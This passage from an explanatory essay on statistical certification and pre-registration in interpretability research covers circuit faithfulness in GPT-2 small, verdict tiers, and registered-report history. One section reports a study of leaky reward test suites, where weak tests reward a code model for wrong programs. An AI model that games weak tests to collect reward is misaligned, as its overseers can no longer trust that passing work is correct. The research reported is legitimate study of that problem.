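One of the six had kept 256 units at random, and its fidelity was 0.954. Passing at 0.90 under mild swaps is therefore no evidence that the units were well chosen. Another method, hard pruning, scored about 0.10 at every size, which is chance level for ten digits. It scored no better in an extra test with 384 of the 512 units, although 384 random units scored 0.988. The paper doesn't explain why a deliberate method did so much worse than random selection, and a certificate can't show whether the cause is a bad method or a bug in the code.

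### Three heads or thirteen

For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested five circuits by copying their heads' clean values into corrupted runs. These are the results with the betting sequence:

| Heads in circuit | Estimated recovery | Tests to certify 0.90 | Tests to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
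| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The certificate at 0.90 barely separates the circuits. The largest needed 102 tests and the smallest 110, and even a circuit with perfect recovery would have needed 64. The Hoeffding sequence gave different results. Within the budget of 2,000 tests, it couldn't certify the circuits with three and seven heads at 0.90, or any of the five circuits at 0.95. Researchers therefore have to register which sequence they will use to decide whether a circuit passes.

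The number of tests isn't a good measure of quality either, because it depends heavily on luck. In the digit experiment, a version with a fidelity of about 0.92 took 4,725 tests to certify at 0.90. When Asiaee later certified the same version five more times, the median was 1,217 tests, the figure reported above.

The intervals show how much the two circuits' recovery could differ, which a pass for both circuits would not. After 2,000 tests, the betting sequence has a half-width of about 0.005, which puts the recovery of the three-head circuit at roughly 0.959 to 0.969 and that of the 13-head circuit at 0.967 to 0.977. The ten extra heads therefore add at most about 0.02. Whether that justifies a circuit four times the size depends on what the researcher wants it for.

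A better comparison would test both circuits on the same prompts and calculate an interval for the difference, since paired scores often vary less. Asiaee did this for two of the simplified digit networks. The difference was 0.033, with a half-width of 0.067 for the Hoeffding sequence and 0.016 for the betting sequence, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

The three heads in the smallest circuit are Name Mover Heads. Restoring them recovers about 96% of the model's preference for "Mary", but a certificate for restoring the heads doesn't show the effect of removing them. When Wang and colleagues removed them, backup heads took over and the preference barely fell.

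### Checking the guarantee

Asiaee also checked how often the sequences contained the true value, using 500 runs for each setting. The main text reports a range of 0.930 to 1.000 for the betting sequence. The appendix shows that the 0.930 is for a 90% sequence, so it is above the target. That figure comes from the harshest check, in which the researcher looks after every 10 tests and stops as soon as the interval excludes a chosen value. In the same check, the 95% sequence contained the true value in 96.6% of runs. The Hoeffding sequence contained the true value in every run of every setting, a sign that its intervals are wider than necessary.

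This supports the statistical guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the average of the chosen score. Asiaee acknowledges that a certificate doesn't show that the metric captures the mechanism. Estimating a quantity precisely is a separate problem from showing that the quantity reveals the network's causal structure. Lin and Liu make the same point by distinguishing validation from identification.

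*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* suggests why the worse of two circuits can get the better faithfulness score. To isolate a circuit, the researcher replaces the signals from the rest of the network, which changes the conditions in which the circuit's components work. Running more tests would narrow the interval around the score but would not remove this effect.

### A rule against single-threshold verdicts

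Two studies of code-writing models registered interval rules that interpretability researchers could borrow.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied training that rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. Weak tests let some wrong programs through, so the model gets rewarded for mistakes. To find out how much weak tests would reduce the model's ability to solve new problems, Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with either the original tests, about three per task, or roughly 100 extra ones.

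Zhang's registered decisions had to be reported with their margin and the full interval, and under the study's general rules "no conclusion rests on one number crossing one line". The model trained on the weak tests would count as non-inferior if the data ruled out its being worse by 1.5 percentage points, a margin fixed before any pilot data existed.

It ended up 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. Zhang calculated the upper limit of the gap in six ways and got results from 0.70 to 1.07 points, all below the margin, so the verdict didn't depend on the method of calculation. Zhang also warns that the study couldn't reliably detect true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, so the result doesn't show that the weak tests did no harm.

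A favourable verdict also required that the share of rewards going to wrong programs not rise during training. Zhang counted this condition as met because the interval for the trend included zero. This is a much weaker test than the main one, since a small study will often produce an interval that includes zero even if the share is rising. With only five training runs, the condition was easy to meet. Setting a largest acceptable rise and requiring the interval to stay below it would have made the condition as demanding as the main test.

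Zhang did address low power elsewhere in the plan. Two manual checks of how the study would label wrong programs failed before any outcome data existed, and Zhang concluded that the second failure was predictable from the numbers in the registered document. The next version of the plan required every future check to have at least an 80% chance of passing if the labelling was correct.

### Supported, refuted or inconclusive

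*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a preprint about coding agents, defines refutation separately from lack of support. A hypothesis is supported if the 95% interval excludes zero in the predicted direction. It is refuted if the interval lies inside an equivalence band fixed in advance, which is ten percentage points for most rates. Any other result is inconclusive, and there is no verdict with fewer than 20 observations. Dhuri deposited the rules and the analysis code in a public archive before the run.

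Under this scheme, data refute a hypothesis only if they show that any effect is small, so failing to find an effect in a small sample isn't enough. But the definitions don't cover every case well. The table applies them to some invented intervals, for a predicted positive effect and a band of ten points either way.

| 95% interval, in points | What the data show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 25 | a positive effect of uncertain size | supported |
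| −4 to 6 | no effect as large as 10 | refuted |
| −5 to 18 | little either way | inconclusive |
| 1 to 7 | a positive effect smaller than 10 | fits both "supported" and "refuted" |
| −25 to −12 | a large effect in the wrong direction | inconclusive |

The last two rows show problems with the rule's wording that a researcher could fix before collecting any data. An interval from 1 to 7 could get its own label, such as "real but small". An interval from −25 to −12 should count as a refutation, since it contradicts the prediction more strongly than an effect near zero would.

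### Tiers instead of scores

An interval shows how precisely researchers know one quantity, but a claim about a mechanism usually rests on several kinds of evidence. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, therefore sorts claims into tiers:

| Tier | What researchers must have shown |
|---|---|
| Proposed | a precise claim that could be wrong, with at least one measurement |
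| Causally suggestive | removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than removing a random part of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | the mechanism can also produce the behaviour, affects it more than unrelated behaviours, and does so consistently |
| Triangulated | methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds beyond the original prompts or model |
| Validated (within scope) | the account covers every component and has made a new numerical prediction that came true |

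Two other verdicts are not part of the ladder. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several mechanisms equally well, and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it.

The framework has no continuous summary score. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a score such as 0.73 would imply more precision than the evidence supports. It would also hide the difference between a claim supported by one causal experiment and a claim supported by several independent methods. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* adds that two circuits could have the same score but very different strengths, and that researchers shouldn't be able to reach the top tier by accumulating one kind of evidence. The framework therefore sets the tier according to the weakest kind of evidence.

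A certified recovery of 0.95 for three Name Mover Heads shows that restoring them is enough to bring the behaviour back. The second tier of this system requires evidence that the model needs those heads, which the certificate doesn't provide. With only the certificate as evidence, the claim would stay in the lowest tier no matter how many prompts the researcher used.

The tiers still use thresholds. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* requires a measurement reliability of 0.7, and researchers must state how much of the behaviour a mechanism has to reproduce to count as sufficient. A claim must also meet all of a tier's conditions to move up to it. The *Verdicts* page adds five conditions for the third tier, so a true claim with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would meet all five only 59% of the time.

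The boundaries aren't entirely settled either. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page says partly meeting a condition isn't enough, but its *Verdict Anatomy* page puts a claim in the third tier when researchers have only "partially addressed" specificity and consistency. The same circuit could therefore get different verdicts from the two pages.

### What the researcher still has to choose

The margin must be justified on grounds other than statistics. Zhang's margin was 1.5 points, while training raised the models' scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on one set of new problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on another. Weak tests that cancelled more than half of the gain on the first set could still have counted as non-inferior. Because Zhang printed the interval, readers can apply a stricter margin. At 1.0 point, the result would still pass by the main calculation, though not by all six, and at 0.5 it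 would be inconclusive.

Choosing a different score can turn a clear pass into a clear fail. In one of Asiaee's comparisons under heavy swaps, a simplified network had a fidelity of 0.674 (interval about 0.64 to 0.71) when scored by the share of matching predictions, and 0.578 (about 0.54 to 0.61) when scored by comparing the full output probabilities. With a threshold of 0.62, the network would pass on the first score and fail on the second, and each interval would lie entirely on one side of the threshold. Under milder swaps, the two scores gave overlapping intervals.

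Researchers also have to decide what happens after an inconclusive result. In Shi and colleagues' strict tests, a circuit passes unless the data count against it, so an inconclusive result counts as a pass, whereas Asiaee's stopping rule certifies a circuit only if the data support it. The better rule depends on whether it would be worse to accept a faulty circuit or to withhold approval from a sound one.

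Collecting more data often helps, and a confidence sequence allows it without correcting for earlier looks at the results. But the number of tests needed rises steeply as the true value approaches the threshold, and if the value lies exactly on it, at least 95% of studies will never reach a verdict however long they run. A plan therefore has to state the largest number of tests the researcher will run, and whether a circuit still undecided at that point counts as a pass, a fail or neither.

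## How pre-registration has worked in machine learning

A plan that fixes the threshold, the margin and the maximum number of tests protects readers only if the researcher wrote it before seeing the results and then followed it. In medicine and psychology, registries and journals help readers check this. Machine learning has had several proposals for pre-registration, three workshops and one small study with students. In a number of 2026 preprints, the researchers themselves kept the only record of their plans.

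### Proposals for language research

Researchers in natural language processing had hardly discussed pre-registration when van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer searched the field's main archive for *Preregistering NLP research* (2021). They found four papers that mentioned it. Only two of those shared a plan, and one of the two was van Miltenburg's own.

One proposal lists questions for researchers to answer in advance. Before an experiment, researchers would state their hypotheses, what they will vary and measure, how they will split the data, and how the analysis will test the hypotheses. Before an error analysis, in which people read through a system's mistakes and sort them into types, researchers would state which mistakes they expect, how they will sample the outputs, how many judges will read them, and whether the categories are fixed. Interpretability researchers do something similar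 when they label a feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so the error analysis questions would suit them too.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that registration adds little work, since researchers who need ethics approval have to write a similar description anyway. They would like journals to offer registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before the experiment, but they knew of no journal in their field that offered them. They admit that a dishonest researcher could register several plans, or register a study that is already finished.

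Pre-registration is harder when researchers have to find good training settings by trial and error. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest that they could register the range of settings they will search or the method for choosing among them. They add that a registered plan still covers only one of the possible analyses. A team that registers and uses one ablation method won't learn whether another would have given a different answer, so registration can't replace the multiverse analyses that Mahale and others ran.

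In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) answered the 2021 proposal with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Zeny defends pre-registration and Socart attacks it.

Socart argues that researchers can explore first and register only the hypotheses that look promising. Zeny replies that they should register before collecting any data. Socart objects that each dataset could then support only one registered study, and that few language papers introduce a new dataset. This is less of a problem for interpretability, where a researcher can often generate new prompts in minutes.

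Socart also thinks registration could make people more attached to their ideas. Someone who has publicly predicted a success has a reputation to defend and may work harder to force a positive result out of the data. And a team could register an idea just to claim it, which might discourage others from working on it even if that team never runs the experiment.

Socart also argues that registration makes it no easier to show that a technique doesn't help, since a researcher would have to try every setting, whereas one setting where it works is enough to show that it can help. This is right about sweeping negative claims, but a single study can support a narrow one, such as "Removing this head lowers recovery by less than 0.05 on these prompts, with this ablation method," if the study is large enough and the researcher fixed the 0.05 in advance.

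Søgaard and colleagues present these points as possibilities and don't measure how often they occur. They end by proposing that reviewers require registration only for confirmatory research on applications where a false positive would be harmful, such as legal or medical decision support. A team whose plans changed could relabel its work as exploratory and still publish it.

### A template and six students

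Machine learning already has a safeguard that resembles pre-registration. Researchers set aside test data, develop the model on other data, and are supposed to use the test data only once. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) explains why this isn't enough. Researchers can still try several versions of a prediction task during development and publish the one that looks best, without misusing the test data. In an earlier study, Hofman and others had tried to predict how often people would share a social media post. When they asked whether a post would get at least ten shares, the accuracy was close to 100%, mainly because very few posts get that many. When they asked how many shares each post would get, the same kind of model explained only about 35% of the variation.

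Their template has two phases. Before training any model, the researcher records the question, outcome, data, metrics and baselines. After choosing a final model but before testing it, the researcher records the model's details, whether anyone has already looked at the test data, and any changes from the first form.

This arrangement could work well for circuits. Before searching for a circuit, a researcher could register the behaviour, the metric and the source of the prompts. The search could be as exploratory as the researcher liked. The researcher could then register the exact heads and the ablation method before testing the circuit on new sentences.

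Hofman and colleagues tried the template with six PhD students in 90-minute sessions. The students had to use a 2016 survey to predict depression among teenagers, choosing from 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure. One student decided during training that a different way of filling in missing answers would be better, but kept to the registered one.

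Several students treated the first form as a list of things they might try, and the researchers had to remind them to commit. At the end, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected. Although they had filled in both forms within the previous hour or so, three of the six described going back to the test data, for example by changing the settings and testing again.

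The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the template reduces bias. It suggests, though, that a form won't help much if people don't understand why they are filling it in. Someone who downloads the template also won't have researchers on a video call to catch vague answers, as the students did.

### Three workshops

Between 2019 and 2021, three workshops tried a stronger form of pre-registration, similar to a registered report. Researchers submitted proposals without results, reviewers judged the question and design, and the researchers ran the experiments after acceptance.

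The first trial of pre-registration was a small one at a computer vision conference. CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019) lists five papers from it, while VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer*, a page in an online bibliography, lists seven.

The second took place at NeurIPS. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, wanted to weaken the incentive to beat the best existing score on a benchmark, and hoped to get negative results into print so that other groups wouldn't waste time rediscovering them. PMLR's volume of finished papers, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains 23. It doesn't list the proposals that didn't lead to a finished paper, so it gives no completion rate. But seven of the eight projects that had contributed talks at the workshop are in the volume.

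The third workshop, at NeurIPS 2021, did much worse. *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2021) lists ten accepted proposals, but only three became papers in the results volume, according to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). The other seven include the only proposal about interpretability, a plan to evaluate methods that rate how much each part of an input mattered to a network.

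The missing teams had about six and a half months between acceptance and the final deadline. They may have run out of time, moved on to other projects or published elsewhere. If some gave up because their results were disappointing, the workshop lost findings it was meant to preserve. Fear of rejection is an unlikely reason, because second-round reviewers only checked that the researchers had tried in good faith to carry out the plan.

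The organisers' 2021 announcement, NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, calls the 2020 round a "successful pilot study" and mentions several requests to repeat it. Neither year's announcement gives a criterion for success, although the workshop was about registering criteria.

Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the 2019 and 2021 workshops had apparently not yet led to publications or to a change in practice. They didn't mention the 2020 workshop, which had produced 23 papers. They seem to have been right about practice, since later that year Hofman and colleagues still thought that researchers who build predictive models don't commonly declare their important choices in advance.

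### What registered reports did in psychology

Psychologists have used registered reports for longer than machine learning researchers have. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. That hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers, which are the success rates Wiseman and Watt cite.

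Researchers often use registered reports to replicate experiments they doubt, which would lower the success rate. But the rate was still only 50% among the 30 registered reports that weren't replications. Researchers may also have saved their riskiest ideas for registered reports because publication is guaranteed, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap comes from less biased analysis or from journals publishing negative results.

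Pre-registration without a reviewer has a weaker record. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 studies with a psychology journal's pre-registration badge (*Comparing dream to reality*, 2021). Only two had followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none.

Many of the deviations may have been sensible, but a reader who saw the badge would have assumed that the researchers had followed their plan. To find out otherwise, the reader would have had to compare the plan with the paper line by line. Most interpretability researchers who pre-register are in the same position as these psychologists, because no reviewer has approved their plans.

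### A file in the researcher's own repository

Hofman and colleagues suggested that researchers could commit their pre-registration forms to a code repository. This is free and fits how programmers already work. Agarwal and colleagues committed the form for their study of sign errors, and Mahale's registered plan is also a dated entry in a repository.

Git labels each saved version of a plan with a date, but the date comes from the researcher's computer, where it can be set to anything. Git also gives each version a fingerprint calculated from its contents and history. If somebody else recorded the fingerprint before the experiment, comparing fingerprints would reveal any later change to the plan. If the repository was private until the paper came out, nobody else could have recorded the fingerprint, and the researcher could have rewritten the whole history.

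| Where the plan was | What readers can establish | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| In a private file, released with the paper | what the final plan says | the researcher wrote or edited it after seeing the results |
| In a private repository, released with the paper | the dates the researcher's computer gave | false dates, or deleted plans |
| In a public repository before the experiment | that outsiders could have copied it in time | earlier runs that nobody reported |
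| In an independent registry or archive | that the plan existed on that date | earlier runs, or several rival plans |
| With a journal, as a registered report | that reviewers saw the plan before the results | earlier runs |

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, the October 2026 audit of automated explanations, is in the first row because the team plans to release its decision rules with its code. Dhuri, who used a public archive, is in the fourth row.

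Pre-registration can still work well when researchers keep careful records of it. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published model that learns to simulate a four-legged robot and tested its inventors' claims about it. Singh committed decision rules to git before collecting the data for them, and published each rule with its verdict and how long before the data it was committed. Singh stopped calling one rule pre-registered because it was committed 2.9 hours after its runs had finished, which a reader who saw only the date would probably not have noticed.

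The main registered test supported the original claim. A simulator trained on its own predictions made smaller errors over 368 steps than one trained a single step at a time, on all ten recordings that Singh held out in turn. The tests of other claims were much weaker. Some comparisons had only four independent stretches of data, and even if all four agree, a two-sided test gives a p-value of 2/2⁴, or 0.125. Singh acknowledges that none of these comparisons could have been significant at the 0.05 level.

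Singh also kept to a rule that turned out to be a poor choice. The rule compared two ways of predicting where the simulator would go wrong, using an ordinary correlation, which assumes a straight-line relationship. On whole stretches of data, this test couldn't separate them. An exploratory test based on ranks favoured one of the two, and Singh reported it as exploratory without changing the verdict. Singh also left 24 superseded entries in the log, including nine claims withdrawn because the evidence went against them. Most papers leave such claims out, so readers can't tell how many ideas failed.

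### Earlier runs and pilot data

A time stamp cannot show that a registered plan was the researcher's first attempt. A drug company would struggle to hide a trial with hundreds of patients, but anyone can download GPT-2 small and run a hundred prompts in minutes without leaving a public trace. A researcher can therefore register a plan before the test data exist and still have a good idea of the results.

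Pilot data are harmless if the final test uses new prompts and the researcher reports the pilot, but they can bias the result if they are included in it. Suppose a circuit's true score lies exactly on the threshold, and the researcher registers a plan only if the circuit scores above it in a pilot with 500 prompts. If the final test uses only 500 new prompts, the circuit passes half the time, as it should. If the researcher pools the new prompts with the pilot, it passes 75% of the time, even though the plan has the same date in both cases.

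Bu and colleagues avoided giving a false impression by telling readers which results they had already seen. A reader has to trust a sentence like theirs, which lists the runs that came before the plan, but learns more from it than from a time stamp.

Another solution is to make peeking impossible. Hofman and colleagues describe how the organisers of some machine learning competitions keep the correct answers for the test data secret. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark for circuits has a private test set for the same reason. When someone else holds the data, it hardly matters when the researcher wrote the plan. This works for a shared task such as Mary and John, but a researcher who studies a new behaviour would have to persuade another team to write the test prompts and keep them private.

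### Vague wording and amendments

A plan with a reliable date can still leave the verdict open. Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right, and a team registers that a circuit matches the model if its accuracy is "within 2%". The team tests five circuits, and each measurement has an interval of half a point either way:

| Reading of "within 2%" | Circuits that match, out of 79.0, 78.3, 78.2, 77.7 and 76.0 |
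|---|---|
| At most 2 percentage points lower | 3 |
| At most 2% of 80 lower, which is 1.6 points | 1 |
| Whole interval at most 2 points lower | 1 |
| Any part of the interval at most 2 points lower | 4 |

The team could report one, three or four matches and truthfully say it had followed the plan. It could prevent this by registering the analysis code with the text and running the code on invented data first. If the code and the text disagree, the team will have to say which one counts, preferably before it has any results.

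Researchers sometimes need to change a plan, and an amendment made before the results exist, like Zhang's revision after the failed labelling checks, does little damage. McCann's change was more serious because it replaced a test that the network had failed with one that it could hardly fail, which readers can't learn from the word "deviation". An amendment is useful to readers if it gives the date, the reason and what the researcher had already seen. If the researcher had seen the results, readers also need the verdict under the old rule.

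A public record can also settle disputes about what the plan was. Agarwal and colleagues' paper contradicts itself about which layers the frozen plan specified for Gemma, but readers can check the plan in the repository. They couldn't do that if the plan appeared only in the paper.

### Registering probabilities

In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, so the network might have learned to seek the cheese, the corner or some mixture of the two. Members of the team wrote down their predictions during the project. Before publishing the results, they posted questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* so that readers could commit to probabilities too.

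A common way to mark such predictions is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one researcher had given a 90% chance that steering would flip fewer than 10% of Phi's sign errors, and another had given 30%. Steering flipped 4.1%, so the first would have scored 0.01 and the second 0.49.

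Researchers can expect the best score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and a researcher who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

Probabilities would also make a list of successes easier to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues confirmed 23 of their 29 predictions. If they had given each one an 80% chance, they should have expected about 23 successes, and the result would suggest that they understood these networks about as well as they thought. If they had given each one a 95% chance, they should have expected 27 or 28, and the same result would suggest that they were overconfident. A pass-fail plan doesn't record how confident the researchers were.

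A probability forecast still needs a defined event, and an event such as "fewer than 10%" includes a threshold. But a researcher can give probabilities for several thresholds, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, to make a rough forecast of the effect size. This suits people who think explanations are right to a degree, because the forecast can be slightly or badly wrong. It doesn't tell an engineer whether to ship a fix. It also doesn't guard against secret pilot runs, since a researcher who has already seen the result can safely say 99%.

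### Does registration slow exploration?

Much of what interpretability researchers know came from experiments that nobody could have planned in detail. Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers because removing the main heads had surprisingly little effect. Socart gives a similar example from language research, in which Telmo Pires and colleagues (2019) found that a model trained on many languages could transfer what it learned between them, even between different scripts, and did so best between languages with similar structures. They could hardly have listed those findings in advance. Van Miltenburg and colleagues themselves quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who say their own most important hypotheses came from looking at the data.

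The usual reply is that pre-registration only needs to apply to confirmatory claims. One student in the template study worried that pre-registration would have ruled out an earlier project that had led to important insights about transformers, but then realised that the project had been exploratory, so the template wouldn't have applied.

Socart doubts that exploratory and confirmatory research will stay separate. Someone who finds a pattern by exploring can search for an earlier paper that happened to predict it, then present the finding as a test of that prediction. If registered work gets more respect, supervisors may also push students towards safe hypotheses. Zeny would welcome a shift towards confirmation. Whether that shift would help interpretability depends on how many promising ideas people would drop, which nobody has measured.

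For most work on circuits, though, a separate confirmatory step adds little work. A researcher who has spent months finding a circuit can write down the heads, the metric and the ablation method in an afternoon, generate new sentences and run the test the next day. The step takes much more work when it requires training new networks, or when the behaviour is so rare that the search used up all the known examples. In those cases the researcher can publish the finding as exploratory, as long as the abstract says so and doesn't present it as the result of a confirmatory test.

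Søgaard and colleagues' rule about harmful mistakes also makes sense here. A researcher who is wrong about how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John wastes some of other researchers' time, but patients may get the wrong treatment if a company misunderstands how its diagnostic system reaches a decision. A regulator would therefore have good reason to ask for a registered test on data the company has never seen.
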